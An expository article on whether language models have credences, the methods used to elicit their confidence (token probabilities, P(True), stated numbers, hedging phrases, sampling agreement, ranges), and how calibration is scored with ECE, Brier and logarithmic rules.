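# Eliciting calibrated probabilities from language models, and whether they reflect what the models believe

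## What would it mean for a language model to have a credence?

Language models often answer with a percentage when people ask how likely something is, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether the model's own last answer was correct. Anyone relying on these percentages needs to know whether they are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims given 70% are true. They also need to know whether the model acts as though the chance were 70% when it has to choose or bet. Asking whether the model acts this way makes sense only if it can have something like a credence, which is a degree of belief measured from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

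### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a string of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a reply, the software picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer string.

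Developers pretrain a model by giving it the beginning of a passage, comparing its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusting its parameters slightly so that it would give that token a higher probability next time. Repeating this over a large share of the internet produces a base model, whose probabilities are forecasts about text.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of instructions carried out properly (instruction tuning). They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rated higher. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the resulting models as better at conversing and at telling users what they want to hear. Safety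 training is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse, warn or be careful. A post-trained model still computes a probability for each next token, but that probability now reflects both how a passage would be likely to continue and which replies were rewarded in training.

### Three numbers for one question

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question of who directed the film *Fight Club* as a running example. The answer is David Fincher. Suppose (the figures here are invented) that a model gives "David" a probability of 0.62 as the first token of its reply, and "Fincher" 0.97 as the next. The reply "David Fincher" then has a token probability of 0.62 × 0.97, or about 60%. When asked how confident it is that Fincher directed the film, the same model writes "95%", which is its stated probability. When offered bets on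 the claim, it will stake up to four dollars to win one, but no more. A bettor who cares only about average winnings would set that limit at a credence of 80%, so the model's revealed probability is 80%.

The 60% is the easiest to rule out as a credence, because most of the missing 40% may have gone to replies that make the same claim, such as "Fincher", "It was David Fincher" or "The film was directed by David Fincher". Lin, Hilton and Evans, who trained GPT-3 to put its confidence into words in 2022, pointed out that token probabilities reflect uncertainty over how to word a claim, so when a claim has many paraphrases, each one can have a low probability. Adding up the probabilities of the paraphrases sometimes works for a simple claim, but a complex claim has too many, and it is unclear which ones to count.

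A yes-or-no question looks like a way out, and Keeling and Street try several versions of it. Say that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" the model gives 55% to "Yes", 10% to "yes", 5% to "absolutely", 10% to "No" and its variants, 12% to "probably", and 8% to words that answer nothing. Reading the credence off "Yes" alone gives 55%, an arbitrary choice, since "absolutely" affirms the claim just as well. Adding the affirmative words gives 70%, but then the yes-words and the no-words together fall short of 100%. Dividing the affirmative share by the affirmative and negative shares together repairs that:

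credence = P(yes-words) / [P(yes-words) + P(no-words)] = 0.70 / 0.80 = 87.5%

This leaves out the 12% on "probably", even though "probably" expresses an attitude to the claim just as "yes" does. There is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of the word "probably" with a 70% chance of "yes". Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also change all the probabilities, even though the claim is the same.

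This argument shows that a token probability is not itself a credence, but whether it carries information about one is an empirical question.

### Belief as a guide to action

The idea that bets reveal belief was already old when the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926. Ramsey asked what it could mean to believe something to the degree two-thirds. As Suppes (2006) recounts in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, he considered the intensity of a feeling of conviction but rejected it, because people have hardly any feeling about the things they take for granted. He settled on a causal property of the belief, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it".

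Ramsey thought betting was a sound way to measure degrees of belief, though inexact and too narrow. An extra dollar means less to someone who already has many, so the odds a person accepts reflect their attitude to money as well as their belief. He therefore started from the general rule that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. When they decide how to act, they multiply the value of any good or bad outcome that depends on an uncertain claim by a fraction, which is their degree of belief in that claim.

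One of his illustrations is a traveller on an unknown road who could ask for directions. Suppose taking the wrong road wastes an hour and a detour to ask takes ten minutes. If the traveller has credence p that the road is right, the expected delay from walking on is (1 − p) × 60 minutes. Asking is worthwhile if this exceeds ten minutes, which happens when p is below five-sixths. A traveller who walks on without asking has therefore shown a credence of at least five-sixths.

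We can infer a traveller's credence from his choices because we know the drawbacks of each option and that he wants to arrive soon. It is much less clear what a model wants. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot receive the winnings of a bet, and that nobody knows whether it would care about them. The same problem affects proper scoring rules, which reward forecasts so that reporting one's actual credence gives the best expected score. A model could be instructed to maximise a payoff whether or not it wants money, but its bets would then depend on both its credence and how well it follows the instruction, so a strange result could come from either.

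Suppes's deeper complaint is that a belief known only by its effects remains an unknown cause, much as electric current was for the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who could describe what it did without knowing what it was. By 1929, Ramsey himself had given up the psychological reading. His note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

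### Interpretation from outside, representation from inside

Interpretationists, chiefly the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, deny that the unknown cause is a problem. On their view, a system has beliefs and desires if supposing that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Dennett calls such a system "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", a phrase quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) contrasts people, who qualify, with apples, which don't. The model's credence about Fincher would then be the single number that best predicts everything the model does with that claim, and the 60%, the 95% and the 80% would be three pieces of evidence about it.

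Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test and found that one inferred number per case predicts the answers and choices of the most capable models well. They also discuss a model that gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet that pays two units if the event happens and loses one if it does not. On average, the bet is worth taking at any credence above one-third. Yet a model that is averse to risk, or that requires a margin on every bet, would predictably refuse it, and an interpretationist can accept a mismatch as long as it is regular. But a model that always stated a higher probability than the one it acted on would be perfectly predictable too, so predictability alone cannot show that the stated probability guides the behaviour.

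Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question of whether models have beliefs into one about dispositions to act and one about internal representations. Herrmann and Levinstein rely mainly on internal representations, arguing that models behave in few ways and cannot be paid, whereas researchers can read and alter every internal value. The shortage of behaviour is a weaker reason now than in 2024, because Smolin and Wilder collected sixteen answers and decisions on each case. Researchers usually study the representations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read truth or confidence from a model's internal activations. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards that a probe's findings should meet before anyone calls them beliefs.

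A representation of a model's credence should be accurate on matters where the model ought to know the answer, but accuracy alone is misleading. An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell scored well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

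The next requirement is that degrees of belief be coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability, stay the same when a claim is reworded, and extend to combinations of claims. Coherence can be tested without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should still sum to 1. Coherence is too weak a requirement on its own, though, because scores that track a different property, such as "true and easy to verify", can also be coherent.

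Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that a model should represent truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or arithmetic, so that a probe trained on one can be trusted on the other. They acknowledge some evidence that models don't do this. Marks and Tegmark found that the internal direction marking truth differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

The last standard, use, requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output. One can test this by shifting the internal value for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and checking whether the model now recommends a newspaper for the rain. For a credence, the test would have to be graded, so that if the internal value is lowered from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds the model accepts should fall to match. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that no comprehensive test of use exists.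 A model can meet each of the four standards to a greater or lesser degree. Later work has taken up these standards. For example, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites them to argue against attributing a belief to a model on the basis of a single verbal report.

### Do the methods measure anything?

Keeling and Street hold that researchers mean it literally when they write that a model is 75% confident. The phrase cannot be shorthand for facts about the next token, because researchers apply it to claims about films and chemistry. It is also not just a name for a useful number, because the developers of these methods say they want honest models, and honesty requires the number to match the model's own confidence.

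Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. They take a credence to be a real mental state that helps cause behaviour, rather than the construct derived from choices that economists use. A model that navigates an environment described in text and then describes the layout might be relying on degrees of confidence about that layout, or it might be exploiting statistical patterns in language. Probes can recover truth from a model's activations better than chance, but a probe would succeed equally well if it had found something like a desire that happened to correlate with truth. These doubts depend largely on the mentalist view of credence. An interpretationist who accepts Smolin and Wilder's results could consider it mostly settled that capable models have credences.

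Keeling and Street's last claim, that present methods may fail to track models' credences even if models have them, matters most for measurement. A model samples the tokens of a stated probability, so a single report is one of several it could have given. Asking a hundred times and counting the answers helps, but the count depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. A model that splits 70 to 30 between "Yes" and "No" at temperature 1 splits about 84 to 16 at temperature 0.5 and 60 to 40 at temperature 2, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training. That removes the distortion but doesn't explain why frequencies should equal beliefs. A person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film would probably say yes every time if asked a hundred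 times.

The objection that a model's answers are random draws seems the weaker one, since a thermometer with fluctuating readings still measures temperature. It is harder to dismiss the objection that nothing links the answers to a belief.

A common reply is that people are no better. In Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue posted in January 2026 on a Columbia University statistics blog, a speaker retreats from "beliefs" to "pseudo-probability vectors" as the audience objects. The speaker protests that people's beliefs also shift with the method of asking, often break the probability axioms, and need not explain what people decide. The evidence on human speakers supports this. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people use and understand "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%. People also say 50 when they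 mean 47, and they hedge more when speaking to a superior or when the consequences are serious.

Perfect consistency is too much to ask of a model, but dropping that requirement doesn't show that a model's statements of confidence are caused by credences. When another person says "I'm fairly sure", our shared biology and history suggest that the words have the usual sort of cause. A model trained on human writing would produce the phrase whether or not anything inside it played that causal role, so Keeling and Street exclude models' self-reports from their evidence that models have credences.

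### Calibration and sincerity

When people hedge, what they say can differ from what they believe even if they are not confused. A doctor may think a complication very unlikely but still call it a real possibility, because the patient ought to take it seriously. Checking calibration, the agreement between probabilities and frequencies, does not reveal this kind of gap. To find it, we would have to check sincerity, in the sense of agreement between the stated probability and the credence that guides behaviour.

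A model that repeated the rain forecasts of a good weather service would be well calibrated, since rain would follow on 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance. But if it consistently scheduled outdoor events as though the chance on those days were 40%, its forecasts would be insincere. Lin and colleagues noted that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. A model could also be sincere but badly calibrated. It might give 90% confidence in each of its answers to trivia questions and take exactly the bets that a 90% credence would justify, but be right only 60% of the time.

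Checking calibration requires many known outcomes, while checking sincerity requires a second measurement of the same credence, from the model's bets, decisions or internal states. Sincerity can therefore be checked even on questions that nobody can yet answer. Suppose a model put the risk of some procedure at 5% before safety training and puts it at 20% afterwards. If its bets and recommendations now fit 20% as well, the training has changed the probability it acts on, for better or worse. If they still fit 5%, the model is shading, which means stating a probability that differs systematically from its credence.

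## How is a probability obtained by asking?

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Kazakhstan and it correctly replies "Astana". Almaty was the capital until 1997, and Astana was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, so text from different years gives different answers. There are six common ways to ask the model how sure it is. The table uses invented figures to show what each might return for this model.

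| Method | What the user needs | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the probability of the reply | Token probabilities | 58% |
| Ask "Is this answer true?" and read the probability of "True" | Token probabilities, or many repeated answers | 81% |
| Ask for a number | Text only | "95%" |
| Ask for a likelihood phrase | Text only, and a way to turn phrases into numbers | "Highly likely" |
| Sample ten answers and count those that agree in meaning | Text only, ten times over | 7 out of 10 |
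| Ask for a range | Text only | "70% to 95%" |

### Reading the model's own probabilities

The first method gives the token probability of the reply. This leaves out the probability of other wordings of the same answer, such as "Nur-Sultan" and "The capital is Astana", which is the same problem as in the *Fight Club* example. Many companies also don't let users see token probabilities.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the wording problem by printing lettered options under each question, so that each answer is a single token. Here the options might be (A) Almaty, (B) Astana and (C) Tashkent, and the experimenter reads the probability the model gives each letter. Their largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities, and adding five solved examples to the prompt improved calibration further. But these probabilities only measure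 confidence relative to the listed options. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse.

For open questions, the model grades its own answer. It first produces an answer, such as "Astana". It is then shown the question and this proposed answer, and asked whether the answer is true or false. The probability it gives to "True" is called P(True). This measures uncertainty about the claim, because the wording is already fixed when the model grades the answer.

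Models tend to judge their own answers plausible, however, which raises P(True). Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) well calibrated only when the prompt included examples of graded answers. These examples improved calibration more than they improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its other answers before it graded one also helped, since a conflicting answer such as "Almaty" is a reason to doubt "Astana".

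### Asking for a number

Asking for a percentage works with any model that writes text. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic problems. They gave it about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's answer and a target confidence equal to its success rate on problems of that type. This target is crude. As they acknowledged, the same approach could give "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

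They then tested the trained model on other kinds of problem, scoring it by the average squared gap between its confidence and the result (0% for a wrong answer, 100% for a right one), so lower scores are better. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the stated numbers scored 22.0, compared with 37.4 for token probabilities and 34.1 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers scored 15.5, no better than a constant guess (15.3) and worse than token probabilities (10.4). GPT-3 had learned something about its own accuracy, but how well this carried over depended on the kind of problem.

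Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, skipped the training and asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama 2 model for probabilities. Psychologists had found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives, so the researchers also asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. In the running example, the model would have to write down "Almaty" and give it a probability.

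On a set of science exam questions, the extra guesses cut ChatGPT's calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. But its score for telling right answers from wrong ones barely changed, from 0.744 with one guess to 0.763 with four. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the calibration error fell from 0.389 to 0.203, but the score for telling right from wrong also fell, from 0.545 to 0.455. Listing alternatives seems to have lowered ChatGPT's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which improves an overconfident model's calibration but doesn't help identify which answers to doubt. Having the model reason step by step before answering did not improve calibration.

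In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence models stated on school mathematics problems was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and far above their accuracy. They suggest that models may be imitating the way people talk about confidence. One of the remedies they tried was to ask for a confidence in each step of the reasoning and multiply them together, so that five steps at 95% gave 77%. Another was to ask in a fresh chat how likely the answer was to be correct. Such prompts reduced overconfidence, though less in more capable models, and no method was consistently the best.

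Small models still state confidence levels that cluster heavily near the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and six of them stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of trials. Two of the models never stated a low confidence in over 500 trials. Asking for one of ten categories instead disrupted the models' answers. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that the spread of these models' token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the confidence they state.

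Larger models give more varied numbers, sometimes even when asked the same question again. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that when researchers repeatedly asked Claude for a rating on the same question, the typical spread was about six times as large on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, as on the broader exam MMLU-Pro. A single stated percentage is therefore less dependable on hard questions, where a user might most want one.

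### Asking for a phrase

A phrase can stand for a range of probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt that shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with its own range. "Highly likely", for example, means 80% to 90%. This avoids a false impression of precision, but 91% and 99% get the same phrase.

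If the prompt gives no ranges, the user has to decide what probability each phrase stands for. Tian and colleagues compared two methods. One used the average meaning that 123 people gave each phrase in a survey. The other used the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions, so if 60% of its "likely" answers were right, "likely" meant 60%. Switching from the first method to the second cut GPT-4's calibration error on the science questions from 0.148 to 0.028. The improvement comes from the conversion, not from better judgement by GPT-4, and it lasts only while the model keeps using the phrases in the same way.

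### Sampling answers and counting agreement

A user can also ask the original question ten times in separate chats, instead of asking the model how confident it is. Suppose the model answers "Astana" in some form six times, "Nur-Sultan" once and "Almaty" three times. Counting only identical strings would understate the agreement, so the user has to group the answers by meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues developed a widely used way to do this, called semantic entropy, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes in three steps. The first is to sample the answers. The second is to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. The third is to compute the entropy of the groups, where p_k is the share of answers in group k:

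H = −Σ p_k log p_k

If the judge groups Nur-Sultan with Astana, two names for the same city, the groups are 70% and 30% and the entropy is 0.61, using natural logarithms. If it treats them as two cities, the shares are 60%, 10% and 30% and the entropy rises to 0.90. If all ten answers match, the entropy is 0. Entropy measures the spread across all the answers, while the confidence in "Astana" is its group's share, which is 70% when the two names are grouped together. A variant in *Semantic Energy* (2025) weights each answer by its token probabilities instead of counting answers, so it requires access to those probabilities.

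Sampling measures how much the model's answers vary, so it misses mistakes that the model makes every time. A model that always said "Almaty" would have zero entropy and look certain. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that repeated sampling also adds computation and instability.

Xiong and colleagues tried to get more varied answers by rewording the question or adding a false hint such as "I think the answer might be Almaty". They reasoned that an unsure model would change its answer, though a model might also do so to agree with the user. They also combined agreement among samples with the confidence stated in each. If three samples read "Astana, 90%", "Astana, 80%" and "Almaty, 70%", counting gives Astana 67%. Weighting each answer by its stated confidence gives (90 + 80) / (90 + 80 + 70), or 71%.

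### Hedging words and the spread of answers

In ordinary conversation, models express doubt through words like "I think" or "possibly". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether these hedges match the spread of sampled answers. For each claim they estimated its decisiveness, meaning the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone. They then sampled 20 more answers and took the share that did not contradict the claim as the model's confidence. The score for a reply with a single claim is

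faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If 14 of the 20 answers are compatible with "Astana", the confidence is 0.7. An unhedged "Astana" has a decisiveness of 1, which is 0.3 above the confidence, so it scores 0.7. A hedge that readers take to mean 70% matches the confidence and scores 1. The researchers averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, which gives a model that never hedges a score of 0.5.

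With an ordinary prompt, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions, because they never hedged. When the models were asked to hedge if unsure, Gemini Ultra reached the highest score, 0.70 on one set, but most scores stayed below 0.60. The models often hedged claims that they made consistently and failed to hedge ones that they made inconsistently. They also declined to answer 10% of questions when asked to hedge, up from 1%, and Yona and colleagues excluded these questions from the scores.

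Their test scores hedges by what people take them to mean, but a model might have its own consistent usage, in which "perhaps" always marks 85% confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, checked this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase, they calculated the average agreement among a model's sampled answers, then measured how far this average was from the agreement on new questions. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all had nearly the same average confidence, so its choice of phrase conveyed little.

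Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 once Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without a hedge. A user can therefore learn something from whether this model hedges, but little from which hedge it uses.

Both studies treat agreement among samples as the model's real confidence, although how often a model gives an answer need not equal its credence. They show only that the confidence a model expresses in words doesn't match the agreement among its samples.

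### Asking for a range

A 50% probability can reflect an ambiguous question or a lack of knowledge. "What was the capital of Kazakhstan in the 1990s?" has two correct answers, so a model that knows the history well might give Almaty and Astana 50% each, as might a model that knows nothing about Kazakhstan. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two cases by asking models for ranges of probabilities.

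They prompt the model for two probabilities for each candidate answer: the lowest it considers plausible and the highest it considers defensible. The lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1, and the software prompts the model again if they do. One minus their sum measures how imprecise the model's probabilities are. The well-informed model might give 45% to 55% for each city, an imprecision of 10%, while the ignorant one might give 10% to 90%, an imprecision of 80%.

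To test this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini work out a letter-scrambling rule from examples. They made the task more ambiguous by randomly putting some letters in lower case, and reduced the model's ignorance by showing it more examples. The imprecision barely changed as ambiguity rose, but it fell along with the model's errors as they added examples. The model's ordinary stated confidence stayed too low even after its errors had fallen.

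Ranges improved less on real questions. Yang and colleagues used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On MMLU-Pro, ranges raised AUROC from 0.733 to 0.786 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.859 to 0.862 for GPT-5, well within the variation between runs. Asking GPT-5 for four guesses, as in 2023, gave 0.873. The method also depends on the model understanding what a lower probability is. It is most clearly useful for ambiguous questions, where a single number cannot distinguish between kinds of doubt, although a related prompt that asked for betting prices detected ambiguity best in the study.

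### When the methods disagree

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three ways of asking five small Qwen2.5 models about their confidence. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels, or decided whether to answer or pass. If the three methods measured the same thing, they should rank the questions similarly, and the researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

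Clustering explains part of this, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering was worthwhile at any credence above two-thirds, but the models declined to answer 26.8% of the questions they had rated 90 or higher. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every measure, agreement among ten samples was about twice as good as the labels at sorting questions by how likely the model was to be right.

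In larger models, by contrast, stated numbers do better than agreement among samples. For GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, Yang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.859 for a stated number, 0.765 for agreement among samples and 0.685 for a sampled version of P(True). Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with the stated number than with agreement. They drew only five samples per question, which makes agreement a coarse measure and may explain part of the gap. Even so, the failure of stated numbers in small models is a poor guide to how well they work in the largest ones.

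A probability that a model states can still be a worse estimate than one calculated from the probabilities of its possible wordings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) lists possible conclusions and the phrases that would express each one, then adds up the probabilities of each conclusion's phrases. In a medical example, one prompt might give "urgent review" 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%, while a rewording gives them 20% and 40%. The total for an urgent case is 60% both times.

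Dixon compared this method with printed percentages on 200 short market commentaries, which the model had to classify as favouring risk, mixed, against risk or unclear. The probabilities from wording matched the reference answer 88.5% of the time and the printed ones 81.5%, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 13 points. The probabilities from wording also scored better on two proper scoring rules. The reference answers were manually audited judgements about what each commentary supported, so the experiment doesn't show which method better predicts the market.

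Tian and colleagues found printed numbers better calibrated than answer probabilities, but they estimated answer probabilities by counting ten free-form replies. Dixon read exact probabilities over a fixed list, which gives answer probabilities a better chance of being well calibrated but requires access to token probabilities and a list that covers the possible answers. The method is also sensitive to layout. In a separate test on two small GPT models, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 94% and 100% of cases when the prompt was paraphrased, but in only 71% and 81% when the evidence was moved ahead of the definitions.

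### Confidence in an answer and forecasts of events

Most of these experiments measure a model's confidence that its own answer is right. People also ask models for forecasts, such as the chance that Kazakhstan will rename its capital again by 2035. A forecast gives the probability of a fixed event, whereas the event that confidence refers to depends on the model's answer. A model that puts the chance of renaming at 10% should answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, with 90% confidence. If a prompt asks for a forecast and then adds "How confident are you?", a reply of "90%" could mean the chance that the name stays the same or the model's confidence in its 10% estimate.

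Estimating a forecast by sampling repeated answers can go badly wrong. If a user asks a hundred times whether the capital will get a new name, the model might output "no" every time, because that is the best answer whenever its credence in "yes" is below 50%. The unanimous answers would suggest certainty, even though the model's forecast leaves a 10% chance of "yes". To get the forecast, the user has to ask for the probability of the event itself, as a number, a phrase or a range, or read the probability of "True" for the claim that it will happen.

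Confidence can also concern a model's general ability to answer a question, before it has given an answer. Kadavath and colleagues called this P(IK), for "I know", and trained models to predict it from the question alone. A P(IK) of 70% means that seven in ten sampled answers would be right. To test whether the models had learned only which questions are hard for everyone, they compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's, which suggests that they had learned a little about their own abilities.

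That kind of self-knowledge helps little with the 2035 question. A model's ability to judge whether it can recall the name of a capital doesn't help it predict what a future government will do, so good calibration on trivia is weak evidence of good forecasting.

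## How is calibration measured, and what does a good score leave out?

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If a model gives Kazakhstan a 10% chance of renaming its capital and the name then changes, the estimate may have been too low, or something unlikely may have happened. Measuring calibration requires many probabilities with known outcomes, which researchers summarize using various plots or scores.

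An invented example shows the differences between them. Three forecasters each give the probability of "yes" on the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is correct for 500 of them.

- Forecaster A always says 50%.
- Forecaster B says 90% on half the questions and 10% on the other half. "Yes" is correct for 450 of the first group and 50 of the second, so B is on the right side 90% of the time.
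- Forecaster C has the same credences as B, but says 70% where B says 90%, and 30% where B says 10%.

### Comparing probabilities with frequencies

A reliability diagram plots how often claims came true against the probability the forecaster gave them. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point is on the diagonal. Forecaster A has one point on the diagonal, at 50%, and B has two, at 10% and 90%. C's points are off the diagonal, because claims given 30% came true 10% of the time and claims given 70% came true 90% of the time.

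Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) drew these diagrams for image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A small 5-layer network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They also pointed out that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal could be based on three answers or three thousand.

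Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. The researcher sorts the probabilities into bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin, conf is the average stated probability, acc is the share of claims that were true, and n_m is the number of claims. Then

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

C's gap is 0.20 in both bins, so C's ECE is 0.20. A and B both score 0, although A's forecasts are useless.

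Two variants of ECE give more weight to large errors. Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, and maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. Suppose a model is off by 0.02 in bins that hold 90% of its answers and by 0.30 in the rest. Its ECE is 0.048, its root-mean-square error is about 0.097 and its maximum error is 0.30. All three measures are still 0 for A.

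A language model can get a low ECE by stating its average accuracy on every question. As *CALIBER* (2026) notes, such a model appears well calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong. This is more likely to happen by accident when the questions are easy. For example, a model that says 99% every time and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of only 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges this weakness of ECE but still reports it as the usual baseline.

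### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the average squared gap between each probability q and its outcome y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (q_i − y_i)²

Lower scores are better. A is always off by 0.5, so it scores 0.5² = 0.25. B scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and C scores 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13.

The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

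Log score = −(1/n) Σ [y_i ln q_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − q_i)]

Lower is again better, and A scores 0.69, B 0.33 and C 0.44. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens has a Brier score of 1 on that question but an infinite logarithmic score.

Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a rule strictly proper when only the forecaster's actual credence gets the best expected score. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines. If the credence is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

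p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, only when q = p.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If we averaged the plain gap |q − y| instead of its square, a forecaster with a credence of 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% but 0.30 for reporting 100%, so this rule favours exaggeration. ECE isn't proper either, a criticism that *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats. A forecaster who knew that half the answers were "yes" could report 50% every time, ignoring everything else they knew, and still expect a nearly perfect ECE. Counting how often a forecast is on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 70% and 90% get the same score. B and C also score the same under this rule, since both are right 90% of the time.

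A proper scoring rule can still penalize misreporting only slightly. If a forecaster thinks a side effect has a 1% chance but says 5% to be careful, the expected Brier score rises from 0.0099 to 0.0115, while the expected logarithmic score rises from 0.056 to 0.081. This fivefold exaggeration could easily go unnoticed in an average Brier score, especially if most of the questions concern more likely events.

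As with bets, a model may also have no incentive to score well unless a developer has trained it on the score. Without that incentive, a proper score still measures the quality of the model's probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that they match what the model believes.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score is the sum of three parts. Let f_k be the share of claims given probability q_k that come true, and f the share of all claims that are true. Then

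Brier = Σ (n_k / n)(q_k − f_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first part is miscalibration, which forecasters call reliability, although a high value is bad. The second, resolution, measures how far the forecasts separate claims that are often true from claims that are rarely true. The third is the uncertainty in the questions themselves, which no forecaster can change. For the three forecasters the parts are:

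- A: 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25
- B: 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09
- C: 0.04 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.13

C's forecasts contain as much information as B's, because anyone who noticed that events C gives a 70% chance happen 90% of the time could relabel C's forecasts and get B's score. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that the other strictly proper scores split in a similar way.

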